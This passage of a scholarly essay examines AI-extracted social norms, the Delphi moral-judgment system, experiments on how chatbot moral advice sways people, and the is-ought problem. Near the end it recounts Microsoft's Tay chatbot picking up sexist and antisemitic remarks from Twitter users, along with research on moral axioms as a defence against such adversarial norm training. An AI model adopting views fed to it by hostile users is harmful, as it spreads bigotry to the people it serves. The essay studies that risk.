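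Asking in the local language slightly raised the correlations, by 0.04 to 0.12. However, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic, none of the models reproduced the differences between the answers that people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had given to the same Arabic questionnaire.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they had given for the United States. The fourth model's answers were closest to those it had given for Australia, with the United States second. But these default answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. An extracted norm that names no group, such as NormSage's advice to listen to others, may therefore reflect how a model portrays Americans more than what any actual population thinks.

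The models were also poor at judging how norms had changed. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier, then compared the implied changes with those between two surveys. Gemini got the direction of change right 65% of the time, and the other three models between 46% and 52%. Guessing that every norm had become more permissive would have been right 56% of the time. This matters because a catalogue of norms may mix current customs with ones that people have dropped.

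On average, 70% of a society's respondents were students, so the survey itself may have been unrepresentative. But the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its correlation. Newer models might do better, though GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 on either measure. It ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have held it back. Eriksson and colleagues used several newer models to help prepare their paper but did not include them in the test.

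Models have similar trouble with moral values. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies and particularly poor for the Middle East. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models overestimated moral concern in countries such as the United States and Canada, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The OpenAI models in that test, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are now old. Still, a catalogue with this bias would make some populations look as if they cared less about morality than they do.

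For everyday norms, a Western advantage is less certain. Eriksson and colleagues found smaller errors for more developed societies, but most of that pattern disappeared once they accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

### Telling a norm from a habit

All these tests measure what models learned in training. A new workplace or online forum may have norms that are not in any training data, so a program has to infer them from members' behavior. Wynn and colleagues tested this ability in a debating group whose rules they had invented, so a newcomer that began to write "brimble" must have learned it from the other members.

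A newcomer that follows the rule hasn't necessarily recognised a norm, because it might just be copying everything the others do. The members' quirks help distinguish the two possibilities. A pure imitator will copy the quirks along with the rule, whereas a newcomer that has worked out what the group enforces can ignore the quirks, because the group does nothing to newcomers that leave them out. By this test, the models were largely imitating.

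The rules the programs wrote down show the same problem. In one case, the group required a star symbol, but the newcomer's program wrote that every response must include "velmish", which was only a quirk. In another, the only rule was to use the phrase "As an AI language model". The program's description included the phrase but added that members must reason clearly and in line with standard economic or scientific principles. Nobody in the group was enforcing that added requirement, though it sounds sensible and would fit in a catalogue of extracted norms.

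Copying everything can be a reasonable strategy for someone who does not yet know the rules. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a drawback by limiting the newcomer's replies to 200 words and giving the other members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Young children, who also copy pointless actions, do so less when copying has a drawback, but the models mostly kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best at following the rules, the newcomer's accuracy on the exam questions and its compliance with the rule both fell by more than half. Even when copying is prudent, a program that then writes "members must open with a sonnet" has described the group wrongly.

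The result may not hold for every system. Wynn and colleagues ran the norm-inferring components on fairly small models, and the components designed to track the group's sanctions copied somewhat fewer quirks. Real norms also often serve a purpose, which might make them easier to recognise than a rule about "brimble". On the other hand, the newcomer could test its guesses by leaving something out and seeing whether the group objected, which a program that reads a film script, such as NormSage, cannot do.

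### Which descriptions the evidence supports

Models are a good source for what Americans on average think of everyday conduct, provided that somebody checks for ambiguous wording. They also seem to reflect much of what societies have in common. They are a poor source for how societies differ, and a worse one for a group when they have only a few of its conversations to draw on, because they can easily present a habit as a rule. In those cases, an extracted norm is better treated as a question to put to members of the group. Someone who wants to rely on the guest norm should ask people in Delhi whether they would think less of a host who offered only once, and ask people in Ohio the same question before calling it a difference between India and America.

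## Does labelling the output "descriptive" stop it from working as moral advice?

A traveller who types a question about second helpings in Delhi into a program and reads "it's rude" may not know that the reply is an opinion, or whose opinion it is. The traveller would know both after asking ten people in Delhi. The researchers who built Delphi, a prominent program of this kind, nevertheless held that it only describes people's moral judgments.

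Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, designed Delphi to judge any everyday situation described in a few words. It rates helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. They put a demo online, and the public sent it more than four million queries.

### How Delphi arrives at an answer

Jiang and colleagues trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of moral judgments by crowd workers. About 87% of the examples come from *Social Chemistry 101* and 9% from *Moral Stories*. The rest come from three smaller datasets, which cover clear-cut moral cases, offensive social media posts and pairs of actions to compare. People made far fewer than 1.7 million judgments, because the researchers reworded each one several times. For example, each of the 12,000 *Moral Stories* has two actions, and each action appears in six wordings, which makes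 144,000 examples.

Delphi takes questions in three formats. In the free-form format, the user describes an action, and Delphi rates it as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion and adds a short phrase. For example, Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

In the yes/no format, the user enters a moral claim and Delphi agrees or disagrees. For "we should not pay women and men equally", it returned "No, we should". Jiang and colleagues automatically reversed rules of thumb to get training examples for this format. The rule "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" also appeared in reversed form as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no, it is kind" as the right answer.

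In the relative format, Delphi picks the more acceptable of two actions. It rated stabbing someone with a cheeseburger more acceptable than stabbing someone over a cheeseburger. The demo later dropped this format.

On new examples from the same collection, Delphi's answers matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. So it predicts these workers' judgments well when a situation resembles the training data, but it is less reliable elsewhere. Delphi rated practising drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and performing genocide as okay "if it creates jobs". It also rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean.

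Jiang and colleagues treat Delphi as descriptive. On their account, it reports that people think abandoning babies is bad, and does not itself assert that abandoning babies is bad. But it returns "it's bad" without "people think", so its answers look like assertions. As in von Wright's parking example, the wording alone doesn't settle whether an answer is a report or an assertion. If it is a report, though, the user has to learn that, and whose views it reports, from somewhere else. The training data also includes questions such as "should I yell at my coworker?" Someone who asks that probably wants to know what to do, not what crowd workers would say.

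Delphi's answers would also be better descriptions if they showed how widely shared each judgment is. Jiang and colleagues trained it on the actions, situations and judgments in *Social Chemistry 101*, but not on the workers' estimates of how many people would agree. Delphi can therefore answer "it's wrong" whether nearly everyone accepts the rule or half the population rejects it.

### The case that Delphi prescribes anyway

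In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues objected that Delphi is prescriptive whatever its makers call it. They extended the criticism to all programs of this kind in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022).

Talat and colleagues mainly argue that Delphi prescribes because it generates moral judgments. A moral judgment ranks actions or states of the world as better or worse, so it states how things ought to be. They accept that the training data might help to measure what a population thinks, provided that researchers justify the method against surveys and other established methods. They object to using the data to build a program that issues a judgment on any new situation.

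They hold that providing ethical judgments is prescriptive "regardless of context", which seems too strong. A lawyer who predicts a guilty verdict does not convict the defendant. A social scientist could run Delphi on thousands of sentences to estimate how American crowd workers would label them, without telling anyone how to behave. The objection is much stronger against the demo, where a person asks about an action and reads "you shouldn't". Because the same program can serve both purposes, we can't tell from a label on the program which one it is serving.

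The researchers themselves may have slipped from describing moral views to giving moral advice. Talat and colleagues point out that the original Delphi paper highlighted answers that some of its authors considered approximately correct, including that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're pregnant. If Delphi only predicts what crowd workers think, the researchers' own views on coffee in pregnancy are irrelevant. Delphi also returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you're Mormon, and "it's bad" for drinking soy milk if you're allergic to soy. These answers don't show whether they are based on health, religious law or morality, which a user who is neither pregnant nor Mormon would need to know.

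Talat and colleagues add that nobody is accountable for the verdict. A crowd worker who writes that it is rude to run a blender at 5am could defend that view, but Delphi's verdict on a new situation may be a view that no worker holds. The workers don't know about the verdict and can't change it, and the program can't take responsibility for it.

An advice column is more accountable than a program's verdicts, because a named columnist signs it and readers can write in to disagree. A company could narrow this gap by accepting liability for its program's verdicts. But paying for damage is different from having a reason for the verdict, and a person the verdict went against would want to hear the reason.

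That person may also have no way to contest it. Talat and colleagues imagine a program like Delphi inside an autonomous system, where other layers of software hide its moral predictions. European data protection law gives people some rights to challenge automated decisions, but they need to know what to dispute. Suppose a dating site blocks a message because a program rated it rude. To object on principle, the sender would have to know which norm the program applied and whose norm it was. NormSage does better than Delphi here because it stores each norm with the source dialogue and an explanation. The sender could then reply that people on the site don't hold the norm, or that the message doesn't break it.

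Talat and colleagues think societies form and revise their ethics through debate, which is why they reject the average judgment as a substitute for ethics. On this view, a program that gives verdicts and leaves no room for disagreement would damage the process that produced its own training data.

### Is Delphi like an opinion survey?

Jiang and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper by comparing Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and reports the most common answers by country or region. They argue that Delphi's outputs can describe common moral opinions without being instructions to adopt them, just as the survey's researchers can publish those answers without endorsing them. Concluding that everyone should follow the dominant opinion requires a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they do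 not offer. They also say they do not endorse using Delphi to make decisions.

They are right that an additional argument is necessary, since it would have to supply the bridge premise. The comparison with a survey is weaker. The World Values Survey identifies the population whose views it reports, whereas Delphi gives a single verdict without identifying whose view it is. Delphi also extrapolates to new questions, while the survey covers only those its respondents answered. It is hard to believe that most Americans would accept genocide if it created jobs, so Delphi's answer is false as a report as well as monstrous as advice, and labelling it descriptive does not make it correct.

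A report can also spread a view without endorsing it. Jiang and colleagues themselves cite Bicchieri's claim that people are more likely to say others should avoid an action if they believe most people try to avoid it. Participants in the "phooshing" experiments made much the same inference.

Some of the uses that Jiang and colleagues recommend don't involve anyone reading Delphi's answers. They had it rank possible sentences for a story so that a more morally positive one would be chosen, and other researchers used it to steer software agents in text-based games. These experiments are reasonable and probably harmless, but when a program chooses what to do by Delphi's ratings, the ratings function as instructions. The same is true of the norms that NormCraft passes to its second model. A notice addressed to human readers makes no difference in either case.

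### What the 2025 version changed

Delphi's developers made narrower claims when the work appeared in a journal in 2025. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, describes a system that predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States, and specifies that the judgments come mainly from educated, white crowd workers. This is an improvement because it tells readers whose views Delphi reports. The change is incomplete, though, because the paper still explains the yes/no format as showing whether "general society" agrees with a claim.

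The 2025 paper also shows how hard it is to keep to pure description. In one test, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them, and the researchers counted every failure as evidence of bias. That doesn't follow if Delphi only describes the crowd workers' views. If the workers were prejudiced against homeless people, an accurate description would include the prejudice.

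In the earlier paper, Jiang and colleagues had acknowledged that they used prescriptive standards to evaluate Delphi. They also had annotators correct its answers to about 78,000 queries from the demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities. A version trained on the corrections failed on only 0.7% of the statements. Crowd workers supplied these judgments too, but the researchers chose the topics to reduce bias.

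Another version, Delphi Hybrid, adds ten general principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". For a query about mass genocide for the greater good, it collects Delphi's ratings of the whole query, its parts and some paraphrases. Delphi rates "achieve a greater good" as positive, which conflicts with the verdict that follows from "do not kill". The program then searches for the most consistent combination of ratings, which in this case gives a negative verdict.

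With Delphi Hybrid, accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult, morally charged queries that people had sent to the demo, and fell by 2.0% on the original collection of judgments. We would expect a small loss if the principles sometimes overrule the crowd, although the extra processing may also introduce errors. Users can trace which rating or principle led to the verdict, which partly answers the complaint about contestability, but the system doesn't identify anyone who is answerable for the choice of principles.

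The two papers also differ on whether a machine should ever give moral advice. The earlier one says that people should not use Delphi for ethical advice. The 2025 paper says that Delphi is "not ready" to serve as an authoritative guide, and that theorists and society should debate whether an improved successor might one day advise people directly. "Not ready" implies that the problem is quality, which progress could solve. Talat and colleagues deny this and call such programs "unsafe at any accuracy".

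The disagreement depends on what one thinks these systems lack. Better training can remove absurd verdicts about drums and genocide, but it does not by itself give people someone to argue with. Current chatbots partly meet that need, since a user who objects can get a longer defence or a retraction, which is more than Delphi's short answers allowed. But a retraction in one conversation usually does not change the answer the next user gets.

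### What a disclaimer can do

Delphi's demo carried a notice that people should not use its outputs for advice. The NormSage paper has a longer disclaimer, citing Talat and colleagues, in which Fung and colleagues deny that their norms form a universally binding ethical system. They intend the norms as separate intuitions and principles that help to explain what people in a conversation take for granted. They also restrict the data to research and require users to complete an agreement, which does more than a disclaimer because it can keep some users out.

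The disclaimer denies only that the norms bind everyone everywhere. The guest norm could still bind hosts in India, and a reader could easily take it that way. Fung and colleagues also hope that NormSage will guide communication between cultures and help people avoid violating norms. This hope is compatible with the disclaimer, because advice on how to avoid giving offence assumes only that the reader wants to avoid it and leaves open whether the norm deserves respect.

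The disclaimer is harder to reconcile with another of the program's functions, detecting violations. NormSage can label what a speaker says in a conversation as contradicting a given norm, as it did when Mr Khan talked over the property manager. People usually hear "you violated a norm" as a reproach, even if the researchers meant it as a classification.

A disclaimer can limit what the researchers assert. Given what Fung and colleagues wrote, it would be unfair to accuse them of claiming moral authority for their norms. A disclaimer can also shift responsibility to the user, which may suit a developer. But it cannot control how people use the norms, and it is easily lost when somebody copies one into a travel guide or a chatbot's instructions.

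The evidence on whether a disclaimer works on people who do see it is indirect. The experiments below used general chatbots, not Delphi or NormSage, and none tested a notice like Delphi's. Several did vary whether people knew the advice came from a machine, which is a very simple warning.

### How highly people rate machine moral judgments

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports a variation on the Turing test in which 286 American adults read ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an action was or wasn't wrong, with actions ranging from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and a university student wrote the other. The participants did not know this at first, and only seven guessed that a machine was involved.

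They rated GPT-4's passages as better overall. They preferred GPT-4 on seven of the ten qualities, including trustworthiness, fairness and virtue, and there was no clear difference on the other three. The preference was consistent across people but modest. The median score for overall quality was −1.4, on a scale from −10 (choosing GPT-4 in every pair) to +10 (choosing the student in every pair).

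Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. Four out of five participants were right more than half the time. Many mentioned word choice and length as clues, and GPT-4's passages were longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style. GPT-4 was also compared with students on an introductory philosophy course, although the researchers had picked the best answers from 68 of them.

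*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of an expert, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice from both on 50 of the column's dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and saw no significant difference in nuance. In a separate study, participants also preferred GPT's moral explanations to those of ordinary people, but the differences were small.

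The word "perceived" in that title matters because the participants were members of the public, who may overlook flaws that a specialist would notice. Some of Appiah's columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, raise both problems and try to correct them. They used 20 of Appiah's dilemmas published after GPT-4's release and gave the model a sample of his writing to imitate. Their judges included business students and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. When the judges didn't know who had written what, they found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When they had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

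Meincke and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 642 people in three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas, and 72.6% of their choices were for human advice over advice from an AI. Another group read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, and the human share fell to 53.2%. In the third group, which read the same advice without labels, it was 46.3%. Labelling therefore reduced support for GPT-4's advice by about seven percentage points, much less than the 19-point difference between the group that read labelled advice and the group that read none. Part of that larger difference may come from the wording of the question, because the first group was asked whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others were asked which advice was more useful.

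### Whether people follow them

High ratings don't show that machine advice changes anyone's mind, because people can admire advice and still ignore it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested whether advice changes people's judgments more directly, using two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, somebody can switch it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, somebody can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

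Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. Each participant read one of these answers and then judged one version of the problem. The researchers attributed the answer to an AI chatbot for some participants and to a "moral advisor" for others.

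The advice influenced judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Naming the chatbot as the source made no statistically significant difference. In the bridge version, the chatbot's influence looked somewhat weaker than the advisor's, and the difference only just missed the usual threshold for significance, so disclosure may have had a small effect, but it clearly didn't remove the influence.

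Participants also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without it, but the judgments people said they would have made without it also differed according to which advice they had read. A warning that relies on readers to correct for a program's influence may therefore fail, because many won't notice the influence.

Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it means the result describes attentive readers. The result also concerns trolley dilemmas, which few people ever face. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert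 advice did. The advice did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. People who worried more about making mistakes were easier to influence, but trust in AI was unrelated to how easily people were influenced.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied everyday choices between one's own interests and other people's. They asked whether people who change their minds are convinced by the reasons or defer to the adviser. For example, people defer when they accept a physicist's word about an unfamiliar state of matter, but they weigh a reason when they decide against buying a mountain bike because a friend points out that their commute is flat and paved.

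Their first study attributed the same machine-written advice either to a language model or to a human philosopher. Participants considered the human more trustworthy but found the model just as persuasive. In the second, participants used a real chatbot that first gave them either sensible or inappropriate advice. The quality of this first advice made no detectable difference to how persuasive the chatbot's later advice was. In the third, the chatbot gave good reasons for its recommendation, no reasons, or absurd ones. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive.

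Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer one response at a time, accepting advice that looks good enough. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and they did not preregister the first study. Still, the third study has an uncomfortable implication for Delphi and for catalogues of norms. People may defer to a bare "it's rude" even though it comes without an argument.

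Deference can be reasonable, though, when the question is factual. A visitor to Delhi could defer to a well-tested program about what hosts expect. Many philosophers find it more problematic to defer about what is right, partly because doing so does not improve one's own moral understanding. A descriptive label would be useful if it led people to defer only about the facts. The experiments give little reason to expect this, since information about the source had so little effect on how far people followed the advice.

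The influence is more worrying because the advice can be unstable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the way a user tells the story and the format of the question can change a model's verdict on the same moral conflict, including whether it blames the narrator. Two friends who describe the same quarrel to a chatbot could each get support for their own side.

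People say they are reluctant to consult machines on moral questions. Participants in Aharoni and colleagues' study rated their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. That reluctance may fade with regular use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had spent a week asking chatbots for advice were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert. That study covered advice in general, so it doesn't show that people feel the same about moral questions.

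The experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues measured judgments about described situations. No participant had to push a stranger or give up anything of their own. Machine advice can change what people say is right, but how often it changes what they do is much less certain.

If people respond more to an answer than to facts about its source, those facts belong in the answer. "It's rude" could become "most of the American crowd workers we asked called this rude, and a third did not". This wording would keep its meaning when copied, and a person who disagreed would know whose opinion to dispute. Jiang and colleagues similarly ask, among their ideas for future work, whether systems could report a spread of moral opinions instead of one. These experiments did not test such wording. It would probably still influence some readers, but they would at least have read a report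 of what people think.

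## Can facts about what people approve tell us what we ought to do?

Suppose a program correctly reports that 87% of people in Delhi think badly of a host who offers food only once. A visitor hosting a meal there could accept this and still wonder whether she ought to offer a second time. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with "is" claims about God or human affairs, then switch to "ought" claims without explaining how these follow from the earlier ones.

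### The missing premise

When it starts from an extracted norm, the kind of argument Hume complained about looks like this:

1. Most people in society S judge act A wrong.
2. Therefore, A is wrong.

An argument is valid if its form guarantees a true conclusion whenever the premises are true. This one is invalid. "Most people in S judge the sun smaller than the earth; therefore, the sun is smaller than the earth" has the same form, and in many past societies the premise was probably true. A bridge premise repairs the argument:

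1. Most people in S judge A wrong.
2. Whatever most people in S judge wrong is wrong.
3. Therefore, A is wrong.

The conclusion now follows, but it depends on line 2, which no survey of S could establish. Line 2 also seems false. In the 1950s, most Americans disapproved of marriage between black and white people, but there was nothing wrong with those marriages.

A defender might instead claim that such marriages were wrong in 1950s America. If "wrong in America" only means that most Americans disapproved, the conclusion repeats line 1. If it means that the couples ought to have separated, the conclusion is as hard to believe as before.

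*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considers a different bridge premise, that "machines ought to have our values". This premise lets us validly infer how engineers should build a program from the values we hold. But the same example counts against it, since a program built in 1955 ought not to have shared the majority's view of marriage.

The logician Arthur Prior pointed out that a valid argument can have an "ought" in its conclusion and none in its premises. For example, if most Indians approve of offering food twice, it follows that either most Indians approve of this or hosts ought to lock their doors. But the argument would be just as valid with any other clause in place of the one about doors. *Hume on Is and Ought* (Pigden, 2011) therefore restates the principle to exclude such cases: if an argument's premises contain no "ought", its validity never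 depends on an "ought" in its conclusion.

### Could "wrong" just mean "disapproved of"?

Line 2 would need no defence if it were true by definition. Pigden's example is the inference from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife". The meaning of "bachelor" guarantees the conclusion, although the form doesn't, since "Obama is a Democrat; therefore, Obama has no trousers" has the same form. Adding the definition as a premise makes the argument valid. If "wrong" meant "disapproved of by most people", we could add that definition to an argument from extracted norms in the same way.

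G.E. Moore devised the open-question argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) to rule out definitions like this. He tests a definition of "good" by asking whether something that fits the definition is good. Take the proposal that the good is whatever we desire to desire. We can understand someone who doubts whether it is good to desire to desire a thing, so Moore concludes that these are two different notions. By contrast, anyone who wonders whether a bachelor is unmarried doesn't know what the word means. Moore also distinguishes asking whether something is good from asking whether people approve of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that the test works equally well for "right", "ought" and "duty".

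Hume denied that logic alone could derive moral conclusions from facts, and Moore made the stronger claim that even logic and definitions together could not. Pigden stresses that Hume himself defined virtue as whatever people would approve of when well informed and unbiased. So Hume thought approval highly relevant to morality, but not every kind of approval. He could have said that most Americans of the 1950s were neither well informed nor unbiased about mixed marriages.

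The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) reviews well-known weaknesses in Moore's open-question argument. A definition can be correct without being obvious, so a question may seem open even to someone who understands both words. William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore assumes what he has to prove, because people who accept a definition will regard the question as closed. Most philosophers still think Moore succeeded against attempts to define moral words in purely descriptive terms.

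Defining "wrong" as "disapproved of by my community" also faces a more direct objection. The definition implies that someone who says "my community disapproves of this, but it shouldn't, because there is nothing wrong with it" is contradicting himself, when he is at most mistaken.

### Searle's promise

John Searle tried to show that an "ought" can follow from facts after all. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts from something a man called Jones said:

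1. Jones told Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones made Smith a promise.
3. So Jones took on an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones has an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle adds premises to the steps that he considers free of moral content. Step 2 requires normal circumstances, meaning that Jones speaks English, is serious and sober, and isn't acting in a play. Step 3 relies on the definition of promising. Steps 4 and 5 require other things to be equal, since Smith might release Jones from the promise, or something more important might prevent Jones from keeping it. Deciding whether other things are equal can involve a value judgment, but Searle thinks it doesn't have to, because often nobody has a reason to offer against paying. If a critic still objects, Searle can move the condition into the conclusion, since "other things being equal, Jones ought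 to pay" is still an "ought".

Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, traces the problem with Searle's derivation to the word "promise". Someone can report that Jones did what people call promising without accepting the practice of promising. Only a speaker who uses the word without that reservation is committed to the conclusion that Jones ought to pay. Flew compares "promise" to words such as "infidel" and "kulak", which also carry a judgment along with their factual conditions of use. We can agree that a person meets the factual conditions for "infidel" and still refuse to draw the hostile conclusion. Flew's reply seems right. Searle's derivation looks compelling because hardly anyone wants to opt out of promising, which Flew calls essential to any tolerable social life.

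Even if Searle is right, his argument gives little support to extracted norms. Jones owes Smith money because Jones promised, not because most people approve of keeping promises. A host in Delhi who has promised nobody a second helping has no obligation of this kind. Searle imagines an anthropologist who reports each step from outside and ends with "according to them he ought to pay". He replies that this would be a different argument and would not refute his. Most extracted norms are like the anthropologist's report, so Searle's conclusion does not apply to them.

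Searle also separates the question of whether to keep a promise from whether to have a practice of promising at all, and his derivation addresses only the first. People who disagree about a custom often disagree about whether to have it at all, as with caste rules on who may eat with whom.

A program could still help with step 2, because local usage determines which words count as a promise. A visitor to Delhi who hears "you must come to dinner" may need to know whether this is an invitation or a pleasantry. An accurate program could help establish that the speaker has made a commitment, though the commitment would come from the speaker, not the program.

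### If moral facts are natural facts

Ethical naturalists think moral facts are natural facts, of the kind scientific methods can discover. Many of them compare goodness with water. Water is H2O, but nobody could have learned this by thinking about the word "water". Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, even though someone who only knows what the words mean can still ask whether a thing with that property is good.

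Hume's point doesn't refute naturalism either. "This glass contains water" does not logically imply "this glass contains H2O" unless we add that water is H2O. The naturalist similarly adds a premise linking natural facts to moral ones, and regards that premise as a discovery about the world.

The authority of extracted norms depends on which natural property goodness is. The encyclopedia defines naturalism as the view that moral facts don't depend on anyone's beliefs or attitudes, so wrongness can't simply be disapproval. David Copp proposes that to be good is to promote social cooperation. To apply this to the guest norm, researchers would have to find out whether repeated offers help people get along, and the offers might do so even in a city where most people find them tiresome. Peter Railton holds that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of that person would want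 for him. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels terrible and doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Asking Lonnie what he wants would not reveal that he should drink clear fluids.

Some naturalists, known as Cornell realists, accept a theory of meaning that would give extraction a larger role. They hold that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates people's use of it, much as "water" refers to H2O because H2O is what people were responding to when they used the word. A program that studied thousands of uses of "wrong" might then help to identify wrongness. But it would have to find the property behind the usage and not just repeat the most common verdicts, just as chemists had to study water itself, and not just people's opinions about it, to learn its composition.

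Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised an influential objection to the Cornell theory in 1991. They imagine a planet where people use "wrong" to blame one another and guide their actions, just as we do, but where a different property regulates their use of the word. On the Cornell theory, "wrong" means something else there, so they and we are talking about different things. Yet we would seem to be disagreeing with them about what is wrong. Philosophers still dispute how much weight such intuitions deserve.

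Derek Parfit and others also object that natural facts describe how the world is and can't by themselves be facts about what we have reason to do. Railton accepts that people who don't care about morality may have no reason to act morally. If he is right, even a program that detected moral facts perfectly might not give every user a reason to comply.

### Whether more data would help

Builders of AI systems often infer values from records of what people chose. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Hume's point to this practice. Suppose a rater prefers a chatbot reply that tells a host to stop after one offer. The rater may be acting on a deep conviction about hospitality or on a whim, conforming to others, misreading the replies, or trying to influence the chatbot's future behaviour. The recorded choice is the same in every case. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of behavioural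 data can resolve the ambiguity, because what people chose and what they ought to choose are logically distinct.

More data can help researchers learn what raters believe, but not whether those beliefs are correct. Researchers can often tell a conviction from a whim by asking raters again a month later, or from a misreading by explaining the replies to them. A million more raters would make the estimate of opinion more precise, and newer ratings would keep it current.

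An engineer might reply that the data don't have to supply the moral framework. Designers can assume a framework and use data to fill in its parameters. For example, they could assume that a host should do whatever spares guests the most discomfort on average. Let *p* be the chance that a guest who refuses food is actually hungry, *h* the discomfort of going hungry, and *a* the annoyance of a guest who isn't hungry and has to refuse again. The host should then offer a second time if

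*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *a*

Suppose surveys put *h* at 3 and *a* at 1. If 40% of guests who refuse in Delhi are hungry, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the host should offer again. If only 10% are hungry in Ohio, the figures are 0.3 and 0.9, so the host should stop. These numbers are invented, but they show how much data can contribute once a framework is in place. The same principle leads to different advice in the two places because the share of hungry guests differs. With an estimate of *p* for the American guest of an Indian family in Ohio, the principle could also settle that case, which NormSage's catalogue could not.

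The data do nothing to support the framework, though. Someone who thinks respect for guests means taking their first "no" at face value could accept every number and still reject the advice.

Spizzirri answers that assuming a framework only moves the is-ought gap elsewhere. He objects to the assumption that people's values form a utility function, which scores every outcome on one scale, and calls it "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) identifies related assumptions behind current training methods, including that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means satisfying preferences as much as possible.

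Moving the gap into an assumption is still an improvement if the designers state the assumption, because people can then argue about it. Spizzirri argues that this assumption is false, relying on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there may be no correct way to weigh a guest's comfort against respect for the guest's word. But other philosophers dispute Berlin's view, and it counts mainly against frameworks that put all values on one scale. A short list of prohibitions doesn't do that, although whoever writes it would still have to say what happens when two prohibitions conflict.

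### Adding a small moral base

In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) proposes building such a base into programs that learn norms. He begins with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up sexist and antisemitic remarks from Twitter users within a day of its release. Olson argues that a program that learns norms only from people can have good ones only by luck, since worse teachers would have taught it the opposite. He would therefore give it a few moral axioms and have it check what it learns against them. If a troll wrote that Jews should be hated, the program would record this as evidence of what some people think, but would not adopt it.

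*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) tests the idea with a program that reasons by explicit logical rules. Four axioms forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources. A fifth requires helping others. The program combines these axioms with general knowledge, such as that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it. Kicking a dog is therefore forbidden, however often someone tells the program that kicking dogs is good.

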